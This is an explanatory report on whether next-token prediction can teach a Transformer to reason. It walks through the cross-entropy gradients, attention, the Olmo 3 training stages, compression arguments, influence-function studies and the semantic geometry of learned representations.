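# Can next-token prediction teach a Transformer to reason?

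## What is being asked, and how is a language model trained?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Developers train it on existing text by next-token prediction. They run the network over trillions of tokens, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network, billions of them in current models) to make that token more probable. Nearly all such models use the Transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

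Systems developed from next-token prediction now solve mathematics and programming problems that people work through step by step, and researchers disagree about what that shows. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, holds that language models do not reason in any proper sense. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, hold that they learn to reason, provided the training data has a certain structure. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. "Next-token prediction" can mean one training method or a whole process that begins with it, and standards for "reasoning" range from writing out some intermediate steps to always following logic. The rest of the disagreement is substantive, and understanding it requires knowing how language models are trained.

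### From text to a gradient

A token is a chunk of text from a fixed list, the vocabulary. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) use the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is 36 tokens long if each character is a token and 7 if each word is. Using characters makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires a very large vocabulary and leaves no way to represent new words. Developers therefore build the vocabulary from common words, fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters, which can spell out any other word. Vaswani's team used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for their English–German translation model.

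A model that outputs one distribution at a time, over the next token only, still defines a probability for a whole text, because of the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training computes a separate loss for each factor. The loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, and the average over tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

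Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives a probability of 0.7 to "Sydney", 0.2 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Melbourne". The next token in the text is "Canberra", so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61 nats.

Working out how the weights should change starts with the raw scores the network produces, one score zᵢ for each token i. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). If c is the correct token, the loss is −z_c + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to each score zᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In the example, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1).

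Gradient descent moves each number a little against its gradient. If one could shift the scores directly, with a step size of 1, "Sydney" would lose 0.7, "Canberra" would gain 0.8 and "Melbourne" would lose 0.1:

| Token | Probability | Target | Gradient on the score | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Canberra | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.50 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

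The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69 nats. The probability of "Melbourne" stays at about 0.10 even though its score fell, because the score of "Sydney" fell much further. The probabilities must sum to one, so when the correct token's probability rises, the total probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts this effect with the explicit penalties for bad choices that are common in reinforcement learning.

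In real training, the scores change only because the weights do. The last step of the network multiplies a vector h, its internal summary of the text so far, by a matrix W to get the scores. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) uses the chain rule to derive the gradient on h, which is Wᵀ(p − y). The gradient on W is (p − y)hᵀ. The calculation then continues back from h through every earlier layer. Each weight θ is updated by the rule θ ← θ − η∇L, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Phuong and Hutter note that, in practice, developers mostly use a refinement of this rule called Adam.

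The correction on the scores depends only on the probabilities and the correct token. If one model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 because it had stored a similar sentence, and another gave it 0.2 after combining several facts, the correction would be (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) for both. Any preference for one route over the other has to come from the variety of the data, the architecture, or the path gradient descent takes through the space of weights.

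### Teacher forcing and autoregressive generation

During training, the input at every position is the true text, a method called teacher forcing. Even if the model favoured "Sydney", the input contains "Canberra" when it predicts the token after the city. When someone uses the finished model, there is no true text to supply the next token, so the program picks one from the model's distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. This is called autoregressive generation, and a wrong "Sydney" becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

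Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that people use one name for both training and generation and so confuse two criticisms. These criticisms need different evidence. The first, that small errors accumulate over a long answer, is about generation. It assumes that training produced an accurate next-token predictor, one that is nearly always right when the text before it is right. If so, a separate program that checks the output and backtracks might rescue the answer. The second is that teacher forcing can fail to produce such a predictor, in which case checking the output afterwards will not help.

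Teacher forcing also lets the model make its predictions for all positions of a document at the same time, because the true text is available in advance. A passage of a thousand tokens therefore supplies about a thousand training examples in one run. Earlier recurrent networks had to process positions one after another, because each internal state depended on the one before. Vaswani and colleagues designed the Transformer largely to remove that dependence.

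### Inside a Transformer layer

The network takes a list of tokens as input and first turns each one into a vector, called its embedding. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without this, the network would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. In the original Transformer, these vectors had 512 entries.

Then come the layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, every position computes three new vectors from its current one by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The names are query, key and value. The query of one position and the key of another give a score, their dot product, which says how much the one should draw on the other. Softmax turns a position's scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q,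 K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the key vectors. The division is there for a practical reason. If the entries of a query and a key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish.

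A language model also needs a causal mask, which stops each position from using later tokens. Without it, the position that predicts a token could use that token, and the training task would be trivial. The mask sets every score that points to a later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. In the text "The cat sat", suppose the position of "cat" has scaled scores of 1 for "The" and 2 for "cat", and "sat" is masked. The weights are then 0.27, 0.73 and 0, so the output is 0.27 times the value of "The" plus 0.73 times the value of "cat".

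One such operation is called a head. The original Transformer ran eight heads side by side in every layer, each with its own matrices and keys of length 64, so that different heads could pick out different relations between words.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately and uses the same weights at all of them. In the original design it expands the vector from 512 to 2,048 entries, replaces every negative entry by zero, and maps the result back to 512:

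FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

Each part adds its output to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it, apart from some rescaling to keep the numbers in range. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so a late layer can use what an early one wrote. The paper describes attention heads as moving information between positions. It also considers a Transformer with no layers, in which each embedding goes straight to the output scores. Such a network can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so everything beyond pairs of neighbouring tokens has to come from the layers.

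After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into scores, and softmax turns the scores into the next-token distribution. One run through all of this is called a forward pass.

The number of layers is fixed before training starts. The original Transformer had six in each of its two halves, and GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. A model therefore uses the same number of layers to produce a comma as to produce the deciding step of a proof. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, treats the number of layers as constant while the input may grow without bound. Under that assumption, a single forward pass appears unable to solve some problems. A model can perform more steps in sequence by writing intermediate tokens, which become part of its input. The survey reports that this method, called chain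 of thought, makes Transformers strictly more powerful.

### The present training pipeline

Hardly any system that people use today is the product of next-token prediction alone. The most complete public record of how developers build one comes from the Allen Institute for AI, where Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate versions of two models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The variant that writes out its reasoning, Olmo 3 Think, went through the following stages:

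| Stage | Material | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | the correct next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and instructions, and some thinking traces | the correct next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens (smaller model) or 100 billion (larger one), with many long documents | the correct next token |
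| Supervised fine-tuning | prompts with example responses, many with long thinking traces | the correct next token |
| Preference tuning | pairs of a chosen and a rejected response | the chosen response over the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | responses that the model itself generates | a high score, often from an automatic checker |

The first three stages produce the base model. Fine-tuning then continues with the same loss on a different kind of text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which follows a closely related recipe, describes it as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the next-token loss. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes later and works on a different principle. The model writes an answer to a mathematics problem, for example, a rule-based program checks the result, and the update makes successful answers more likely. The model has no reference text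 to copy and may reach the answer in any way that passes the check. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy use of Olmo 3, splits this stage into a generator that writes the answers and a trainer that computes the updates. It found that generating the answers took most of the time and energy.

Prediction still takes up most of the training time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the base stages of the larger model took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and everything after them took about 9. They later continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors to make an improved version. But training time is a poor measure of what each stage contributed, and researchers dispute how much of current models' reasoning comes from reinforcement learning.

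The question in the title therefore has two readings. The first is whether next-token prediction alone produces general reasoning. Evidence on this has to come from base models and from small networks trained only with the next-token loss. The second is whether next-token prediction is an adequate first stage, producing a model that later training can turn into a reasoner. The best current systems count as evidence on this second question, but their successes are little evidence about prediction alone. Many public arguments confuse the two readings, because one side cites a model after reinforcement learning and the other responds by criticizing the cross-entropy loss.

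The readings are also harder to separate than they sound. Ettinger and colleagues put thinking traces into midtraining to prepare the model for the later stages. Their base model had therefore practised on worked reasoning before post-training began, though only by predicting the next token. This counts as prediction "alone" if the word refers only to the loss, but not if it also requires ordinary human text. Outsiders cannot check most models for such traces, because the developers publish the weights but not the training data. To allow cleaner experiments, the Olmo team also released a version that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, using data from which they had removed overlaps with the earlier stages.

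### What counts as general reasoning

In this report, reasoning means reaching correct answers to unfamiliar problems by combining steps, across subjects and on problems larger than the training examples. Recalling the solution to a known puzzle does not meet this definition. A model also falls short if it adds five-digit numbers perfectly but fails at twenty digits, or if it can add numbers of any length but do nothing else.

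Other definitions require much less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) represents reasoning as a model producing a set of intermediate steps T and an answer A from a prompt. The steps need not be valid, and the answer need not be right. By this definition, next-token prediction is enough, because text with worked steps is common and a model can imitate its form. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) requires more but still judges by behaviour, namely whether a model can sustain a coherent chain of inference, apply an abstraction in another domain, or revise a conclusion given new evidence. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) divides reasoning that needs no physical body into formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols according to rules, and informal reasoning, which includes intuitive judgements driven by heuristics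 and biases. A rule of thumb that happens to fit the data counts as informal reasoning, but under the working definition it is a shortcut that failure on larger or stranger problems would expose.

Højer takes one of the stricter views, defining reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic manner. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a mapping from each possible context to a distribution over next tokens, and sets two conditions for such a model to behave logically. Rewording a context without changing its logic should move the output distribution by no more than a small amount ε. And if y follows from x by a valid rule, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ given x. Training fits the model to the frequencies of a body of text and aims at neither condition. Højer therefore regards any consistency the model shows as a regularity picked up from the data.

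Højer is right that the loss does not guarantee logical consistency. We therefore cannot assume that training produced a logical procedure, but this does not show that it can't. The Markov description is a weaker argument than it seems, because it fits any machine with a finite memory whose next state depends on its present one, including a computer running a proof checker. Højer says it is not known whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure, and that a good score on his two measures would only show how stable the model's predictions are. Under a definition like that, no behavioural experiment could count as evidence of reasoning, so the definition is poorly suited to a question we hope to settle with evidence.

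Nadgir and colleagues start from nearly the same mathematics but reach a different conclusion. Suppose the next token in a chain of reasoning depends only on the last c tokens. Each possible run of c tokens is then a node in a graph, each permitted next token is an edge to another node, and a complete chain of reasoning is a path. There are vastly more paths than edges. A model that has learned the edges can combine them into paths that were not in its training data, including longer ones. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of randomly drawn example paths needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most the number of edges divided by ε. They also trained Transformers on artificial graphs of this type. In some cases the training set held about one in a hundred billion of the possible paths, yet the model gave more than 95 per cent of the possible paths at least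 a tenth of the probability that an even spread would give them.

When the next token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, by contrast, this economy disappears and the model has to match whole patterns. In their view, pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of one scale, and a model's place on it depends on the data. In one experiment, they relabelled the tokens by a fixed scheme that varied with position, which hid the underlying graph without changing it. The number of examples the models needed rose in line with the number of edges in the disguised version, so the models learned the steps as written and did not discover the simpler structure underneath. These networks meet the working definition's requirements to combine steps and go beyond the lengths they trained on, but only within a single artificial task, so they don't show the breadth across subjects that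 it also requires.

### Four separate disputes

Even with the definition fixed, "Can next-token prediction teach a Transformer to reason?" covers four questions, and answering one often doesn't answer another.

One question is whether a model would have to reason to predict text very well, or could reach a low loss without reasoning. This question is about the training objective, so we can discuss it without mentioning Transformers.

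Another question is about expressivity, which means the functions that a model could compute with some setting of its weights. Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss a popular defence of next-token prediction based on expressivity. By the chain rule, any distribution over texts can be split into next-token distributions, so a perfect next-token predictor exists for any distribution, including one over flawless proofs. This argument is sound but establishes very little, because it doesn't show that a Transformer of a given depth can be that predictor. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the theorems on what Transformers can compute, but they also leave aside how to find the weights.

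Learnability is the question of which expressible functions gradient descent finds with a feasible amount of data and computation. Suppose one setting of the weights adds numbers of any length by carrying digits, and another stores special cases that give the right answer for every sum in the training set. Both can have exactly the same loss on that set, and training may well end at the one that stores special cases. That outcome would not contradict the chain rule or a theorem about expressivity.

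The remaining question is what the models that developers have actually trained do on problems unlike their training examples, and there only experiments help.

Evidence about one of these questions only sometimes bears on the others. If no setting of the weights can compute a function in one forward pass, gradient descent will not find one, however much data it has. But a proof that such weights exist does not show that training will find them. If a trained model fails at long multiplication, the architecture may still be capable of it, and other data might have taught it. Success is more informative. If a network trained only on next-token prediction solves problems well beyond its examples, and the researchers can rule out that the answers were in the data, then the function for that task was both expressible and learnable.

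## Does predicting text well require reasoning?

The argument that it does starts from the lowest loss a model could reach. Let p be the true distribution of the next token after some text, meaning the frequencies in an unlimited supply of text of the same kind, and let q be the model's distribution. The expected loss is the sum of two terms:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. The second, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. The equation follows from writing −ln qᵢ as −ln pᵢ + ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) and averaging over p. Training cannot change the entropy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals p, so the best possible predictor gives every token its true probability.

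Suppose "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 90 per cent of the time and with "Sydney" 10 per cent. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.551 nats, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.226 is divergence. Training can remove only the divergence. A perfect predictor still gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.1, because its target is what people write, whether or not what they write is true.

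A model that predicts the next token perfectly at every position also has the right distribution over whole texts, by the chain rule, so it must capture every regularity in them. Some of those regularities come from calculation. For example, most texts continue "4,817 × 2,369 =" with 11,411,473. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of them probably appear nowhere in the training data, so a predictor that was right about all of them would need some way to multiply. It would also need some way to work out the last line of a proof or the output of a program. If reasoning is defined by the answers a system gives, a perfect predictor of such texts would reason.

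Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," and added that compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what in the world creates them. The same month, in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, he described accurate next-word prediction as learning a world model.

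### Prediction as compression

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the exact link between prediction and compression through arithmetic coding, a method for compressing files with any predictor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each symbol, it keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to the probability the model gave that symbol. In the paper's example, the text is "AIXI". The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the interval becomes 0 to 0.45. It then gives "I" a probability of 0.6, so the interval shrinks to 0.09 to 0.36. The final interval's width is the probability P of the whole text, and specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂ P bits. Each token therefore adds its training loss, converted from nats to bits, to the compressed length. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can have an expected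 length below the entropy.

Why should a good compressor model whatever produced the text? The cleanest answer comes from an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It mixes the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)). The mixture S is at least as large as any one of its parts, so for every text x and every program q

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

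If a program generates the probabilities of the text, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that program's by at most the program's length in bits, however long the text gets. The predictor also gives a short multiplication program more weight than a table of 81 million products, because the table takes far more bits to write down.

A Transformer differs from this ideal in an important way. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and next-token training has no term for the length of the program. It charges for errors on the text, while the weights are free. Delétang and colleagues measured what happens when one counts them. They compressed one gigabyte of English Wikipedia with several methods:

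| Compressor | Compressed size, % of original | With the model's weights included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The last column makes large models look worse than they would on the text they learned from, because a gigabyte is tiny beside a pretraining set. The larger Olmo 3 model takes up 64 gigabytes at the two bytes per weight that Delétang and colleagues assume, while its pretraining text takes up roughly 24,000 gigabytes at four bytes a token. Even at a compression rate of 8.3 per cent, this text would fill about 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights cannot store it all and the model has to rely on regularities.

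Those regularities need not involve reasoning, however. The program gzip shrinks the file by two thirds, mainly by replacing repeated strings. A Transformer with 3.2 million weights, far too small to hold a conversation, shrinks it by 83 per cent. Whatever reasoning contributes to predicting Wikipedia is presumably in the remaining 17 per cent, along with a great deal of factual knowledge.

The largest Chinchilla model, which Google DeepMind trained mainly on text, also compressed image patches to 48.0 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent, according to the full table of results (the abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4). The standard formats compressed them less, with PNG reducing the images to 58.5 per cent and FLAC the speech to 30.3 per cent. The model must have picked up the patterns of each image or recording from the preceding bytes, so it had learned something more general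 than facts about text. But adapting to local patterns is well short of combining steps to solve a problem. The title of *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) makes a stronger claim, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites work that found compression to correlate with performance on other tasks. Such a correlation would also appear if larger models simply improved at everything.

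### What a rare token is worth

All these arguments apply to a model at the minimum of the loss, which real models don't reach. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human text, so we can't calculate how much of a model's loss is divergence from the true distribution. Even when the average divergence is small, a model can make large errors on the tokens that require reasoning, because most tokens are either easy to predict or unpredictable for unrelated reasons.

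Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires reasoning, and that learning to reason raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls from 2.303 to 0.105 nats, a large improvement. Averaged over all the tokens, the gain is

(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 1,000 = 2.197 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0022 nats

A model could lower its average loss slightly more, by 0.0024 nats, by raising the probability of a common word from 0.60 to 0.63, if that word makes up one token in 20. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore differ greatly in how well they reason. Researchers blame some failures on this dependence on frequency. The average loss falls smoothly as models grow, but this is weak evidence about any particular rare skill.

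But a small average gain per token can still be large in total. Over Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, 0.0022 nats per token adds up to about 13 billion nats, or 2.3 gigabytes. A set of reasoning procedures that produced this gain would therefore reduce the total compressed size, counting the procedures themselves, if it took less than 2.3 gigabytes to write down. An enormous number of programs as short as the one for long multiplication would fit in that space.

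Gradient descent, however, follows the slope of the loss, which is steep for a rare token that the model predicts poorly. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.1, the gradient on its score is −0.9. For a common word whose predicted probability already matches its frequency, the gradients from individual examples average out to zero. As the model learns the common patterns, a larger share of the average gradient comes from what it has yet to learn.

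Whether training finds a procedure that would lower the loss depends on whether partial versions of it also lower the loss. If half a multiplication procedure predicts digits no better than guessing, gradient descent won't move the model towards the full procedure. A model of limited size may also use its capacity on things that lower the loss faster.

In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) tested whether training on tokens outside the answer interferes with learning to reason. They trained a small GPT-2 model with 125 million weights from scratch in two ways, computing the loss either on every token of a question and its answer or on the answer alone. Using the answer alone seems more efficient, since nobody can predict the numbers in an arithmetic question from the words before them.

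The main test was PrOntoQA, a set of artificial problems that each list some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. The answer-only model learned faster but stalled at about 80 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The model trained on every token started slowly but reached 100 per cent. On questions that never occurred in training and needed a single step of inference, the answer-only model scored about 70 per cent and the other model nearly 100. Both models struggled with two steps. On text classification, which needs less reasoning, training on every token had little advantage.

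Another experiment shows more directly what the networks learned. Lin and colleagues defined four operations that shift a number by +5, +1, −2 and −8, and trained the networks only on pairs of these operations. They falsely labelled one pair, −2 then −8, as a shift of −6 instead of −10, and left out the same pair in reverse order. A network that had worked out the individual operations would treat the false pair as an exception and answer −10 for the missing one. Training on all tokens pushed the networks towards this solution, and the effect was stronger in networks with more layers.

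Lin and colleagues think the unpredictable tokens act as noise that discourages memorizing. Another possible explanation is that predicting the question teaches the network useful things about the question's structure. They trained a network on everything except the answers and then on the answers alone, and it reached 100 per cent on PrOntoQA, which fits both explanations. In the task with the four operations, learning happened in two stages. The network first fitted the overall distribution until the loss on the random tokens reached its minimum. The answer token then began to dominate the gradient, and accuracy rose. One would expect this order from the argument about averaged gradients. In natural text, the loss on ordinary words doesn't reach a minimum in this way, because there is always a little more to learn about them, so the second stage may overlap with the first or come very late.

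The result does not hold for fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2, training on the answers alone was considerably faster.

### Which documents models learn to reason from

In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), a second interview with Patel, Sutskever said that pretraining is hard to reason about because it is so hard to understand how a model relies on its data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this reliance in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. If the models retrieve stored answers to reasoning questions, documents containing those answers should matter most, but if they have learned procedures, documents that demonstrate the method should matter, whatever numbers they contain.

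The direct way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare. That is far too expensive for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with influence functions:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if document x counted slightly more in training, and multiplying that shift by ∇f gives the estimated change in the answer's log-probability. H is too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it.

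They ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The simple reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope between two points, and linear equations. They chose problem types that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time.

The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. Missing answers don't fully explain these lower figures, because a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

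Documents also tended to have similar influence on different reasoning questions of the same type, but rarely on different factual questions. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern. Documents that gave the slope formula or implemented it in code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the data overall. Code was over-represented both among the documents that most raised the probability of the answers and among those that most lowered it, so more code is not necessarily better.

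Ruis and colleagues point out that they sampled only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might rely on rare documents that contain the exact answers and that the sample missed. The researchers consider this unlikely for problems as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers, especially since the documents they did find were clearly relevant.

A document's influence was mostly confined to one type of problem, which is the more important limit for general reasoning. A document that helped with one slope question helped with other slope questions, but not with linear equations. This is evidence that the models learned several procedures, but it leaves open whether they had any general ability to combine them.

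Experiments that change the training data avoid the uncertainty of influence estimates. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on data generated by simple, explicit algorithms improves particular algorithmic skills, and that which skills improve depends on the data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with a short phase of such data improves later training on ordinary language, code and mathematics. What a model learns from next-token prediction therefore depends heavily on its training data.

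### Can a predictor exceed its human sources?

Next-token loss rewards better prediction even beyond the point where any human could do it. For example, someone can multiply 1,009 by 2,003 and then write "2,021,027 = 1,009 × 2,003". Writing the line takes one multiplication, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring 2,021,027. The loss itself therefore doesn't limit a model to matching the people whose writing it learns to predict, contrary to a common objection that Patel put to Sutskever in 2023.

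The objection is more serious for what a model writes, because a perfect predictor reproduces human mistakes as often as people make them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. Suppose several experts each label an equal share of the data, drawn at random from the same inputs. The model with the lowest cross-entropy outputs the average of the experts' distributions. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

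The proof assumes that tokens are sampled from the model's distribution unchanged. Programs usually divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature near zero makes the model choose its most probable token almost every time. For example, three chess players might each find the best move in two of three positions and blunder in the other, with each player blundering in a different position. The averaged model gives the best move a probability of two thirds in every position, so with ordinary sampling it is exactly as good as each player. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move in all three positions, as a majority vote of the players would.

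Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained Transformers with 50 million weights to predict the text of the games, without showing them a board or the rules, and used only games by players below a maximum rating. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to measure its strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The improvement came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mostly prevented blunders.

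The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker players' mistakes are more varied and so cancel out. They found that moves in common positions were less varied in the 1500 data. Voting fails when people share a mistake. If most texts called Sydney the capital of Australia, a low temperature would make the model give that wrong answer more often.

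A next-token predictor can outperform everyone who produced its data, but Zhang and colleagues say they show only that it removes errors, not that it does any new abstract reasoning. Their theory also assumes that a model is used in the same kinds of situations it was trained on, and they say the theory would have to drop this assumption to cover reasoning.

In his reply to Patel, Sutskever made the more ambitious claim that a good enough predictor could use data from ordinary people to work out what someone with far greater mental ability would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". That requires extrapolation, which the chess experiment did not test. He later told Patel, in the 2025 interview, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

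## How does cross-entropy training shape a model's internal representations?

A model can apply what it learned from one text to a new one only if its internal vectors for the two are similar in the relevant respect. Trained models arrange words and contexts by meaning, even though the training data has no labels marking dogs and wolves as animals, or "wants to" and "likes to" as phrases that take the same kind of verb. The gradients described earlier roughly explain how this can happen.

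The score of word z after context j is w_z · h_j, where w_z is the word's row in the final matrix W and h_j is the network's vector for the context. When z is the correct next word, a gradient step moves w_z towards h_j and h_j towards w_z. If "dog" comes after both "The organism that barks is" and "The organism that hunts in groups is", training pulls both context vectors towards the vector for "dog", and so towards each other.

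### Which words follow which contexts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, work out where all this pulling leads. They start from a matrix S with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context anywhere in the training data, and 0 if it never does. They then subtract from each column its own average. If the vocabulary has V words and n_j different words follow context j, the centred matrix S̃ has the entries

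S̃[z, j] = 1 − n_j / V if word z follows context j, and −n_j / V if it does not.

A small example has four words and six contexts of the form "The organism that … is":

| Word | moves | uses sunlight | barks | has gills | bears fruit | grows from a bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| trout | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| apple | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
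| tulip | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

S̃ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern, or factor, has one number for every word (the vector u), one for every context (the vector v), and a singular value σ that measures the pattern's strength. In the example, the strongest factor has σ = √3 ≈ 1.73 and gives the animals ("dog" and "trout") one sign and the plants ("apple" and "tulip") the other. The other two factors, each with σ = 1, separate "dog" from "trout" and "apple" from "tulip". The animal-plant split comes first because it accounts for more of the table than any other pattern.

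Zhao and Thrampoulidis used a larger table of the same kind, with several plants and animals such as "dog", "tiger", "eagle" and "shark". Its first factor separated animals from plants, and its second separated mammals from the other animals. The first factor also separated the context "hunts in groups" from "uses sunlight for food". Combining the signs of several factors gave nested categories, from animals to mammals to cats. When they trained a model on these sentences, its word and context vectors formed the same clusters, and the vectors for contexts about animals lay near those for animal names.

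A network can factorise a matrix that it never computes, because training is already a search for two factors. The scores for all words and contexts form a matrix WH, the product of the word vectors and the context vectors. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) shows that after long training the scores split into two parts. One part settles at finite values and sets the relative frequencies of the words that do follow a context. If "dog" follows three times as often as "wolf", their scores must differ by ln 3.

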